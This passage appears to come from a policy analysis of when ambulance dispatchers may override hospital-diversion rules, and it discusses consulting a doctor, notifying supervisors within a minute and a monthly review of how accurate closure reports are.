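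The objection is stronger when the alternative is also dangerous, for example if B is forty minutes away. In that case, the dispatcher should speak to a doctor first if one can answer quickly. The nuclear rule is a good model because it requires a second qualified person but keeps that person in the room. A large ambulance service could do the same by putting a doctor or senior paramedic in its dispatch centre.

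Overrides that are each sensible can together overcrowd B, which is another reason to require notice within one minute. But quick notice doesn't help if the supervisor is too busy to read it.

The monthly review lets the service change the rule if dispatchers abuse it. If the share of reported closures that are real falls below the 60% calculated earlier, the service should first find out whether the false reports come from a few dispatchers or from an unreliable source, such as second-hand radio messages. It could then require permission only in those cases and let other dispatchers act freely.
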